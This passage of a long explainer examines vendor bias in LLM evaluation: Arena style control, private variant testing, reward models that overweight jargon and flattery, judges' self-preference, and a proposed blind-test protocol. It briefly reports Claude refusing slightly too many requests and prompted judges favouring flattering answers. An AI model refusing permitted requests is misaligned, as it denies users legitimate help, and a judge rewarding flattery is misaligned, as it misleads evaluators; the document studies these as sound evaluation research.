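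Claude lost votes because of its refusals as well as its style. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, examines battles between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It notes GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also reports that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and unformatted, so the regression may have attributed to style some of the votes that Claude lost by refusing. In that case, Claude's rise overstates how much its style had hurt it.

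LMSYS warned more generally that the regression may remove credit a model has earned. An answer that sets out its reasoning on a hard question is longer than one that doesn't, and may also be better, but the regression can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for reasoning. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to distinguish the two.

### Tone, and the leaderboard now

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of answers from "very negative" to "very positive". When the regression included these features, Claude 3.7 rose again, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, so a vendor whose models write in a neutral tone is at a disadvantage.

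The win rates don't isolate tone, though. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects this comes from people who ask a chatbot to insult them, which a neutral reply fails to do.

Style control began as an optional view. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face has a separate column for it, in which Grok-3 drops from first place to third. Style control later seems to have become the default for text. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators returned the web search leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. This implies that other leaderboards were using style control by default. The operators were still maintaining the style-controlled text data in 2026, when the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that it lacked a new Gemini model.

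Arena's operators had been turning 10% of the site's ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In May 2026 they reported that people in these battles tended to favour a model from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. They now correct for this with another term in the regression, as they do for voters' preference for the answer on the left.

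Arena doesn't give a cause for the same-company advantage. People may like an answer that continues in a style they are used to, or they may have chosen that company's model for the chat because they already preferred it. Models may also be better at continuing text by a related model, in which case the votes reflect quality. Whatever the cause, a vendor whose models people use more often for one-to-one chats would have gained votes from this effect if the operators had not corrected for it.

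### Unequal access to the voters

A vendor can also do well on the leaderboard by learning what voters like. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million battles and found that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none. They name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries, but not Anthropic, so private testing could have lowered Claude's relative position.

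Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

Meta's 27 variants came before the release of Llama 4. Arena's operators called the Llama 4 Maverick entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. This experimental model was the one that fell when Arena controlled for tone.

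To find out what a developer gains by choosing among variants, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only the higher of two such scores still benefits from the noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, this would add about 6 points on average.

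Votes cast after a model's release should gradually remove this gain, as Arena also expected. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave larger but inconsistent gains. One passage reports about 100 points for 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ.

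New votes don't remove real differences between variants. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Arena approves of developers using its site to find their best model, but "best" here means the variant that voters like most. A developer who tests 27 variants has a better chance of finding a style voters like than a developer who tests one. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to the study did not address this incentive to test many variants.

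Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data developers could collect. OpenAI's models received about 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. Arena disputed the claim that open models had received only 8.8% and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. In the study, fully open-source models received 8.9% and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

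Access to arena data can help a developer match voters' tastes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's win rate among human voters would have risen as much.

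The operators changed some rules. They said every developer may test several variants, within the site's capacity. Since September 2025, if they tested a model anonymously before its release, they have marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

### How reward models exaggerate a taste

Reward models can put more weight on style than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured this using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote the result to remove the added feature, so that both answers in the pair were rewrites and shared any side effects of rewriting.

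The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 40% of cases. On average, the reward models moderately favoured the features (a correlation of +0.36 with their preferences), while people slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). Reward models and people agreed fairly well about lists, which both favoured, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

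Prompted judges had similar faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, the labellers chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The answers with jargon in those pairs may have been better in other ways, since people didn't prefer jargon when the researchers varied it separately.

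A reward model can turn a preference as weak as 54.4% into a much larger penalty because it outputs scores rather than votes. A reward model that could use only jargon to tell answers apart would add about 0.18 points for it (ln(0.544/0.456), the calculation used earlier for a vendor's fingerprint). Suppose vendor P writes plainly, vendor Q uses jargon, and their answers are otherwise equal. People who voted as the labellers did would choose P's answer 46% of the time, but the reward model would score Q's answer higher every time.

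Real answers differ in other ways too, so P would still win some comparisons. But the 0.18 points count against P in every comparison and decide the close ones. Training data selected with this reward model will favour Q's answers, so the next model will write more like Q. If people then compare answers from that model and similar ones, the data may contain few good plain answers from which a later reward model could learn that jargon isn't needed.

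The same process applies to lists, but it starts from a stronger preference, which the human raters shared. A vendor with plainer formatting would therefore lose to one that uses lists, whether the grader is a human or a model.

### Can a reader recognise an unsigned answer?

A model's writing style can identify it even when its name is hidden. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new text correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice, but it persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text. Removing lists and bold type therefore doesn't make an answer anonymous.

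A vendor's style also seems to carry over from one model to the next. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper based on arena data, found that answers from OpenAI's models have become easier to read over time, while those from Anthropic's have become more complex. It also found that answers from OpenAI and Google have become more assertive, while Anthropic's have stayed about the same.

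A classifier has trained on thousands of labelled examples. Language models asked to recognise text have usually had no such training, and the evidence on whether they can do it is mixed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from that of people and other models better than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' self-preference grew as they improved.

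Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found by contrast that none of the ten models they tested could consistently recognise its own answers. The models wrote questions that might help them identify their own answers, then tried to pick out those answers from a set of alternatives. They tended to choose whichever answer they considered best, and they largely agreed on which models wrote the best answers. Some apparent successes at self-recognition are therefore doubtful, since a strong model that picks the best answer will often pick its own. Li and colleagues' judges likewise failed to recognise their own students' work.

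These tests measure whether a model can recognise its own text. Narrative bias in a blind comparison would involve another vendor's text, and a judge might associate a style with that vendor's reputation even if it couldn't name the author when asked. A judge that fails a recognition test could therefore still have narrative bias.

Human voters may have a better chance of learning the styles, because Arena reveals the models' names after every vote. Frequent voters can therefore practise matching styles to companies. The operators filter out conversations where a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes. The filter can't remove votes from people who recognised a style without asking.

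### Is a style penalty a bias?

Whether a style penalty counts as vendor bias depends on whether style is part of an answer's quality. Style is often part of quality for a person reading the answer. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a friendly tone can make advice easier to accept. When Karpathy called GPT-5.1 too wordy, he was describing a flaw that made it less useful to him as a reader.

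Caoui's estimates support this view, because voters' preferences varied sensibly with the task. Formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but hurt in most requests for practical guidance. Caoui calculates that improvements in tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the benefit users gained from newer models in practical guidance between 2024 and 2025. A vendor that ignores these preferences is offering those users a worse product, so a low score is fair.

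Such findings are also a reason not to treat style control as a measure of true quality. The method gives each feature one weight for all prompts. If headers improve a travel plan but worsen a short email, a single average weight corrects too little in one case and too much in the other. A vendor whose models adapt their style to the request could lose credit for doing so.

People sometimes reward style over correctness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Surge AI reviewed 500 arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and gave examples of voters choosing an impressive answer over an accurate one. Surge sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable.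 Careful readers also often disagree with one another, as Awuni and colleagues' two raters did.

The same criticism applies to language models used as judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared their preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. If someone uses a judge to compare the accuracy of two vendors' answers, it is an error for the judge to penalise plain formatting, even if readers prefer lists.

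Whether a score should count style therefore depends, in many cases, on what the score is for. Style should count in a leaderboard of what people like to read, but not in a reward model for mathematics. If the purpose is to please readers, the penalty should be no larger than their own preferences justify. By that standard, the reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness was a bias, because the people who read the same pairs didn't share it.

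Attempts to remove a style preference can go wrong for the same reason. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gave its reward models extra training pairs in which the worse answer had an added style feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people preferred the lists and the extra training had taught the models to mark them down.

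## Quality differences, task mismatch and judges' errors

When questions have checkable answers, such as 17 × 23, a researcher can find out whether a judge that keeps preferring one model's work is right to prefer it. This is harder to judge when the preference rests on style, because readers may disagree about whether, for example, a list improves an answer.

### Judges that prefer their own correct answers

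*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw no model names and compared every pair in both orders.

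Models that did better on the tasks tended to choose their own answers more often. On the maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons, compared with 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen would look more biased from those figures alone.

Chen and colleagues then looked only at pairs with one right and one wrong answer. When Qwen 2.5 72B or Llama 3.3 70B chose its own answer in maths, that answer was right about 95% to 97% of the time. On facts and programming, the figure was between 81% and 89%. When these strong models preferred their own answers, they were therefore usually choosing the better one.

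Some of the self-preference was still harmful. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on facts. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two percentages have different denominators. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, a judge's own answer is the right one in 90 and the wrong one in 10. The judge picks its own answer in 88 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Of its 96 votes for itself, 92% are correct, but it still chose its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

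The 86% is based on few cases, because a strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves. It is the plain average of seven rates, one for each opponent. The rate was 100% against five opponents but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the two hardest to beat. The rates also seem to leave out ties, and this omission would raise them. According to the published tables, the smallest Qwen judge chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on only six maths problems, too few to account for the 36% listed as its harmful rate.

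These judges had to give a verdict immediately. When Chen and colleagues let them reason first, the harmful rate in maths fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 71% to 56% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

A judge that backs its own wrong answer may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it got the question wrong itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to separate these explanations.

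They start with questions on which the judge's answer was worse than that of a second model, the reference. They record the probability that the judge assigns to voting for its own answer over the reference's, averaged over both orders. Next they look for other models whose answers to the same question were also worse than the reference's. They put one of these answers in place of the judge's own and ask the judge to vote again. The last step is a subtraction:

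excess self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

The judge, the question and the reference answer are the same in both terms, so the difficulty of the question cancels out.

Qwen 2.5 7B gives a typical result on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. In 2,261 comparisons where its own answer was the worse one, it gave that answer an average probability of 37.6%. It gave other models' worse answers about 32.7%. The difference of 4.9 percentage points is statistically significant, but it is only about an eighth of the 37.6% that an experimenter without this comparison could report as a large bias.

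Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with 16 models and nine data sets, reproducing four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

MMLU was an exception, as seven of the eleven judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, compared with two of the same eleven in maths. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong MMLU answers a probability of 65.4%, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models favour certain persuasive styles, but they did not test this.

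The 89.6% reduction is an average over judges that behaved very differently, some of which preferred the other model's answer to their own. GPT-4 rated its own inferior news summaries about 20 points lower than other models'. Such results can offset real self-preference elsewhere in the average. In maths the average reduction was nearly 99%, even though Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, based on only 20 problems.

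Two answers that are both worse than a third can still differ in quality. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came partly from newer models, such as DeepSeek V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only models of similar ability, or only answers with the same mistake. On AlpacaEval, though, an answer is "inferior" if most of a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 judged it worse, so a taste shared by those three models would count as quality.

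When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some judges but seemed to increase it in Qwen models, which also casts doubt on reasoning as a remedy.

Uncertain judges can hurt a vendor without favouring anybody. Suppose vendor A's lead over vendor B is largest on hard questions, where A's model answers 80 of 100 correctly and B's answers 40. A judge that can't answer these questions and has to guess will give each vendor about half the votes, which hides A's lead.

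Human scores can replace an answer key in this kind of subtraction. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares answers to the same questions from Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models. The researchers measured how far each judge rated an answer above or below the other two, and subtracted the same gap in human ratings. They then subtracted the average result for judges from other families, and found no family preference. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations.

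The average they subtracted last is more relevant to vendor bias, because it would show whether judges from other families tend to underrate the same vendor's outputs. It serves the same purpose as the vendor term that Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out of their regression.

### Ranks that change with the task

If a vendor does badly because of task mismatch, its rank should improve when the task changes, even if the graders and the blinding stay the same. The best-known evidence is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected realistic work assignments from 44 occupations, including accounting and nursing. For 220 of these assignments, people who worked in the occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

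Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the professional's, so OpenAI published a ranking with a competitor's model first.

Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text. The experts' comments help to explain this, since Claude was strongest on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude's most common reason for losing was that it had not fully followed the instructions, and GPT-5's was formatting errors. A panel that tested only plain text would have ranked Claude lower than one that tested only slides, and both rankings could have been right. Karpathy's council discussed book chapters in plain text.

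Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the change in order may partly reflect subject matter. They also report results by occupation, and some occupations were hard for every model. But five tasks per occupation are too few to rank vendors reliably within a single occupation.

The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. GDPval compares products as well as models, because the models worked under different conditions. The researchers ran Claude through its own app so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter.

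Model rankings also vary by task on tests where no judge's opinion affects the score. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) uses a formula to score answers against reference answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on one type of question, with 77%, but came third of four models overall with 51%, behind Gemini 3 (58%) and GPT-5 (54%). *Xpertbench* (2026), which uses expert-written criteria, likewise found that no model led in every field.

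In *BankerToolBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal averages but excelled on different investment-banking tasks, with Claude beating Gemini on 54% of them. The benchmark also shows how one vendor can do badly across many tasks without any bias. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 shared systematic flaws that limited their scores. Each model's score varied by only one or two points over three runs, and the ranking never changed. The researchers traced the low rank to the models' work, although a rank that stable could easily look like bias.

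Models from different vendors can have similar strengths and weaknesses. On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did well in computational mathematics and agriculture, and both did worst in education. If a judge always ranked one of two such models below the other, task mismatch would be a poor explanation.

Some differences in rank may be due to chance. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 3.6 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7, and Astra did better on 41 of the 100 tasks. The difference between two Anthropic models was much larger and clearly real, with Claude Fable 5.1 almost 21 points behind Opus 5.5. A general bias against Anthropic would not produce that pattern.

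### Experts and automated judges on the same work

Expert grading is slow, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To check it, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then calculated

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

Average agreement was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. Agreement was lower for the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this fits earlier evidence that models favour their own responses.

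Low agreement doesn't show favouritism by itself, because the formula ignores the direction of the error. A grader that gave OpenAI too many losses would lower agreement just as much as one that gave it too many wins. Work by capable models is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, so agreement falls for human graders as well. A better measure would be the grader's verdict minus the expert's, averaged separately for each vendor. A positive average for OpenAI and near-zero averages for the others would be good evidence of family preference.

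*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applied newer judges to GDPval tasks. Small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases. The Google judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons, its true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. All 32 involved work by a single model, GLM 5.2, so they can't show whether the judge treated vendors differently.

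A model can be better than its rivals and still overrate how much better it is. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback for programming students written by OpenAI's o1 and by nine teaching assistants. Three researchers rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants'. A language model also graded the feedback, and it rated its own even higher than the researchers did.

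Other recent studies have compared experts with judges. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), 26 people from the payments industry rated five models' assessments of merchant risk, with the models identified only as LLM1 to LLM5. Their ranking largely matched the judges' consensus. But all 26 rated the same five texts, one from each model, so their ratings, though good evidence about those texts, are weak evidence about the models that wrote them.

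*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) has a stronger design because medical specialists and three language models rated the same pairs of answers on the same five scales, with the answering models' names hidden and the positions randomised. A researcher can therefore calculate how far each model judge's ratings differ from the specialists' for each vendor.

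Judges from different vendors can also agree on a ranking when each judge's vendor has a model among the candidates. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to grade larger models from the same three companies on 615 questions. All three judges produced the same overall ranking, although their rankings were identical on only 35% of individual questions. Any preference for their own vendor's models was too small to change the overall ranking.

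Expert ratings would also expose a bias that all three judges share, but they take a long time to collect. *EuroExec* (2026) had two specialists grade each of six models' answers to 413 questions about business decisions, again with the answers anonymised and shuffled. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours.

### Faults of procedure

A vendor can also finish last because of how the experimenter collected or combined the scores. Errors in either step leave traces in the data, so an experimenter should check for them before considering bias.

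Refusals produce a few very low scores among otherwise normal ones, as with Claude's blank answers in MemClaw's panel. These scores lower the model's average but hardly change its median. Every judge gives refusals low scores, including judges from the model's own vendor.

Evaluators can handle refusals by discarding the prompts that cause them. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by the company K-Dense, took 200 scientific requests from K-Dense's users and kept the 178 that all nine models completed. This made the comparison fair for the remaining requests, but it hid how refusals affect users, which a buyer would want to know. Reporting scores with and without the discarded prompts would keep the fair comparison and also show that effect.

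If the experimenter caps response length, long answers are cut off in mid-sentence and many have almost exactly the same length. The service usually also records why each response ended. A cap of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, would remove more than half of an average *EuroExec* answer. Some services count a model's hidden reasoning towards the cap, so a model that reasons at length may have little room left for its answer. The affected vendor will lose points for completeness more than for accuracy, mainly on tasks that need long answers.

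If the judges don't know that the instructions set a 200-word limit, a model that follows it may lose to one that writes 600 words. The word counts will show that the losing vendor's model kept to the limit, and its disadvantage should shrink when the experimenter compares only answers within the limit. Telling the judges about the limit would prevent the problem.

Many models have reasoning settings that control how much computation they use on an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 did better at higher settings, so an experimenter who runs one vendor's model at "high" and another's at its default may be measuring the settings rather than the models. Brueckner and colleagues requested the maximum wherever a model offered that choice, while *EuroExec* used each provider's defaults, but neither rule guarantees equal amounts of reasoning. Large differences in tokens, time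 or cost per answer are a sign that settings may be affecting the results, especially if a vendor falls behind mainly on hard problems. Rerunning that vendor's model at another setting tests this directly.

Faults in the files themselves can also lower a vendor's score. Black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval. A longer prompt with instructions to inspect the work eliminated them, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The experts were right to object to the squares, but an experimenter who saw only the scores might have misjudged the model's professional knowledge. When files have faults of this kind, many graders make the same complaint, mostly about one type of file.

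Judges that barely distinguish better outputs from worse ones are harder to spot, because each verdict looks normal. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested eleven judges on research proposals by swapping the order of each pair. Ten kept the same verdict on overall quality between 71% and 93% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time, about what guessing would give. Such a judge pulls every vendor's results towards the middle, which disadvantages the best vendor most. The signs are verdicts that reverse with the order, frequent ties, scores that cluster around one or two values, and little relation to any outside standard.

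Averaging raw scores also gives judges that use a wide range of scores more influence over the ranking than judges that use a narrow one. In K-Bench, two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, at 8.04 out of ten. The third judge's preference for GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude must therefore have been larger than the other two judges' preferences for Claude combined. For example, if two judges prefer Claude by 0.2 points each and the third prefers GPT by 0.7, GPT leads by 0.1 on average. The scores alone can't show which judges were right, and Brueckner and colleagues describe the top of their table as unresolved. Recalculating the ranking with each judge left out in turn shows whether a vendor's place depends on a single judge.

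## A blind test for bias against one vendor

Suppose judges from four vendors grade the same answers and all rank one vendor, V, last. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges shared so many mistakes that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

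An experimenter can test whether V deserves its rank by running a blind comparison against an outside standard, then repeating it on the same texts with names added and with differences in style removed.

### Decisions to make in advance

The experimenter first writes a plan that states one hypothesis, for example that judges choose V's answer less than half the time when experts consider the two answers equally good. The plan also lists the tasks, rivals and judges, the smallest effect worth detecting and the rules for discarding data. Predictions can be very specific. For example, one prediction in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges from nine providers, was that three named reasoning models would have a position bias below 0.05.

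The test needs new prompts. Some vendor has to come last in any ranking, often partly by chance, so reusing the data that raised the suspicion would exaggerate the effect. Awuni and colleagues split their prompts into an exploratory and a confirmatory set before analysing anything. The average family preference was 6.2 points on the confirmatory prompts, close to the 6.7 points overall. They also fixed their rules for excluding a model or a human rater beforehand, because an experimenter could otherwise drop a rater who weakened the result and justify the exclusion afterwards.

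The tasks should include the kind on which V came last and at least one other kind, to detect task mismatch. Some should have checkable answers. The plan should also state whether the result is meant to apply only to these prompts or to all prompts of the same kind. The second claim needs a wider margin of error, because another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different result. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that evaluators who report average accuracy may not make clear which claim they mean.

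### Running the blind comparison

Every model gets the same prompt, tools and length limit, with reasoning settings as similar as the vendors allow. The prompt should state the length limit, and the judges should know about it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length before judging, but this would remove the conclusion of any long answer that puts it at the end.

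The experimenter removes vendors' names from the answers, including wherever a model names itself, and then reads the complete prompt that the judges will receive, because a file name or a fixed order of answers could also reveal a vendor. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an audit that found that the judges' prompt included the average human score for each item as a target, which the original human raters had never seen. The researchers removed the target and had the same three judges rescore identical responses.

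Each judge sees each pair in both orders, in separate conversations. Awuni and colleagues recommend publishing how often the verdict changes.

Each of the four vendors supplies one judge, so no vendor dominates the panel, but judges from different vendors can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different vendors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared the mistakes of 18 models and also found links between those of models from different vendors. Like Goel and colleagues, they found that judges overrated models whose mistakes resembled their own. It is therefore worth measuring how similar the candidate judges' errors are on questions with known answers before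 choosing the panel.

### The outside standard

An answer key is the best standard where one exists. Otherwise, experts compare the same pairs that the judges see, without names and with the sides randomised. The experts should not know which vendor is under suspicion.

The five checks in Awuni and colleagues' published audit protocol all concern language model judges, but their study also gives an example of how to handle human raters. They recruited raters independently of the research team and asked for a confidence rating with each verdict. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included deliberately damaged responses to catch inattentive raters, and had a more experienced team rate a sample again. The two teams' ratings matched 91% of the time on average, but agreement among the three raters was only 0.28 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

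Experts may recognise a vendor's style, so after they finish rating, the experimenter should ask them to guess which vendor's model wrote each answer. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. With four vendors, random guesses would be right 25% of the time. If the experts do much better than that, the experimenter can check whether they rated V's answers lower when they recognised them.

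### Adding names and removing style

In the second round, each answer carries its author's true name. In the third, the two answers in each pair swap names. In an invented example, V's answers win 40% of the time in the blind round, 33% under true names and 47% under swapped names. The effect of the names is half the difference between the last two figures, or 7 percentage points. The average of those two figures, 40%, is the win rate of V's text with the effect of the names removed.

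This test changes both names at once, so it can't show whether the judges score answers lower under V's name or higher under a rival's. To separate the two, a smaller extra round should put an invented company's name on V's answer and leave the rival's name unchanged.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used a similar set of conditions, including an uninformative badge. Its five small judges compared summaries labelled as written by either a language model or older software. Most tests used two paraphrases by the same model, so neither summary should have been better. When judges gave a direct verdict, true labels shifted votes towards the summary that the label favoured, but swapped labels did not. If the judges had simply been following the labels, swapped labels should have shifted votes too. An experiment with only true labels would have missed this difference.

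Tapwal and colleagues mainly measure what share of the total change in votes follows the label. A judge whose votes barely change can therefore score 100%. They also give no confidence intervals. An experimenter testing for vendor bias should report the change in percentage points, with a margin of error.

In the fourth round, a model from a vendor outside the contest rewrites every answer in one common style, keeping the content and any mistakes. Experts rate a sample of the rewritten answers again, because rewriting can make an answer better or worse.

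The rewriter adds its own style to both answers in a pair, so the effect mostly cancels out, but that style may suit one vendor's judge better than another's. A rewriter trained on a rival's text could also make every answer sound like the rival's. Rewritten text can also keep traces of its original author, as the classifier experiments showed. Repeating the round with an unrelated rewriter is a useful check. If V's share rises with only one rewriter, that rewriter's style may be responsible.

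### The vendor term

If every pair contains one answer from V and one from a rival, the regression for the blind round is

judge's support for V = 0.5 + δ + u + β × (experts' support for V − 0.5) + λ × s

Support is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or a reversed verdict, and 0 for a loss. The judge effect, u, is how far a judge departs from the panel's average, and β measures how closely the judges follow the experts. The variable s is 1 if the judge comes from V, −1 if it comes from the rival in that pair, and 0 otherwise, so λ measures the family preference.

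The vendor term, δ, is the same for every judge. It is how much support V gains or loses across the panel after the other terms account for quality and family preference. If δ is −0.05, the panel's support for V, leaving out family preference, averages 45% on pairs that the experts consider even.

Estimating δ requires an outside standard, here the experts' verdicts. Suppose the judges give V 42%. Then δ is zero if the experts also give V 42% and β is 1, but −0.08 if the experts give V 50%. Without the experts' verdicts, the estimate would be −0.08 whether V's answers were worse or the judges disliked them, so an ordinary panel cannot detect a dislike its judges share.

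The test misses any bias that the experts share with the judges. Suppose V's answers are as good as its rivals', but experts and judges both dislike the plain layout of V's answers and choose them 42% of the time instead of 50%. Then δ is zero, and the test wrongly finds no bias. If the experts share only half the dislike and choose V's answers 46% of the time, δ is −0.04, half the judges' actual bias.

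Careless experts cause the opposite error. Suppose V's answers deserve to win 40% of the time, and perfectly accurate judges choose them 40% of the time. Experts who choose at random on half the pairs will choose V's answers 45% of the time, so subtracting one figure from the other gives a false bias of 5 points. The regression gives a larger false bias, about 8 points, because random verdicts also reduce β. This matters most for a vendor that is weaker than its rivals, which a vendor ranked last may well be. Having several experts judge each pair reduces the problem, and their disagreements help to estimate how much remains. The experimenter can also run the same analysis on another vendor that the experts rate poorly. If the judges appear biased against that vendor too, careless ratings are a likely cause.

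Verdicts on the same prompt are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated with each prompt as one cluster. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results, including mixed models, which can also estimate each question's difficulty.

### Equally wrong answers

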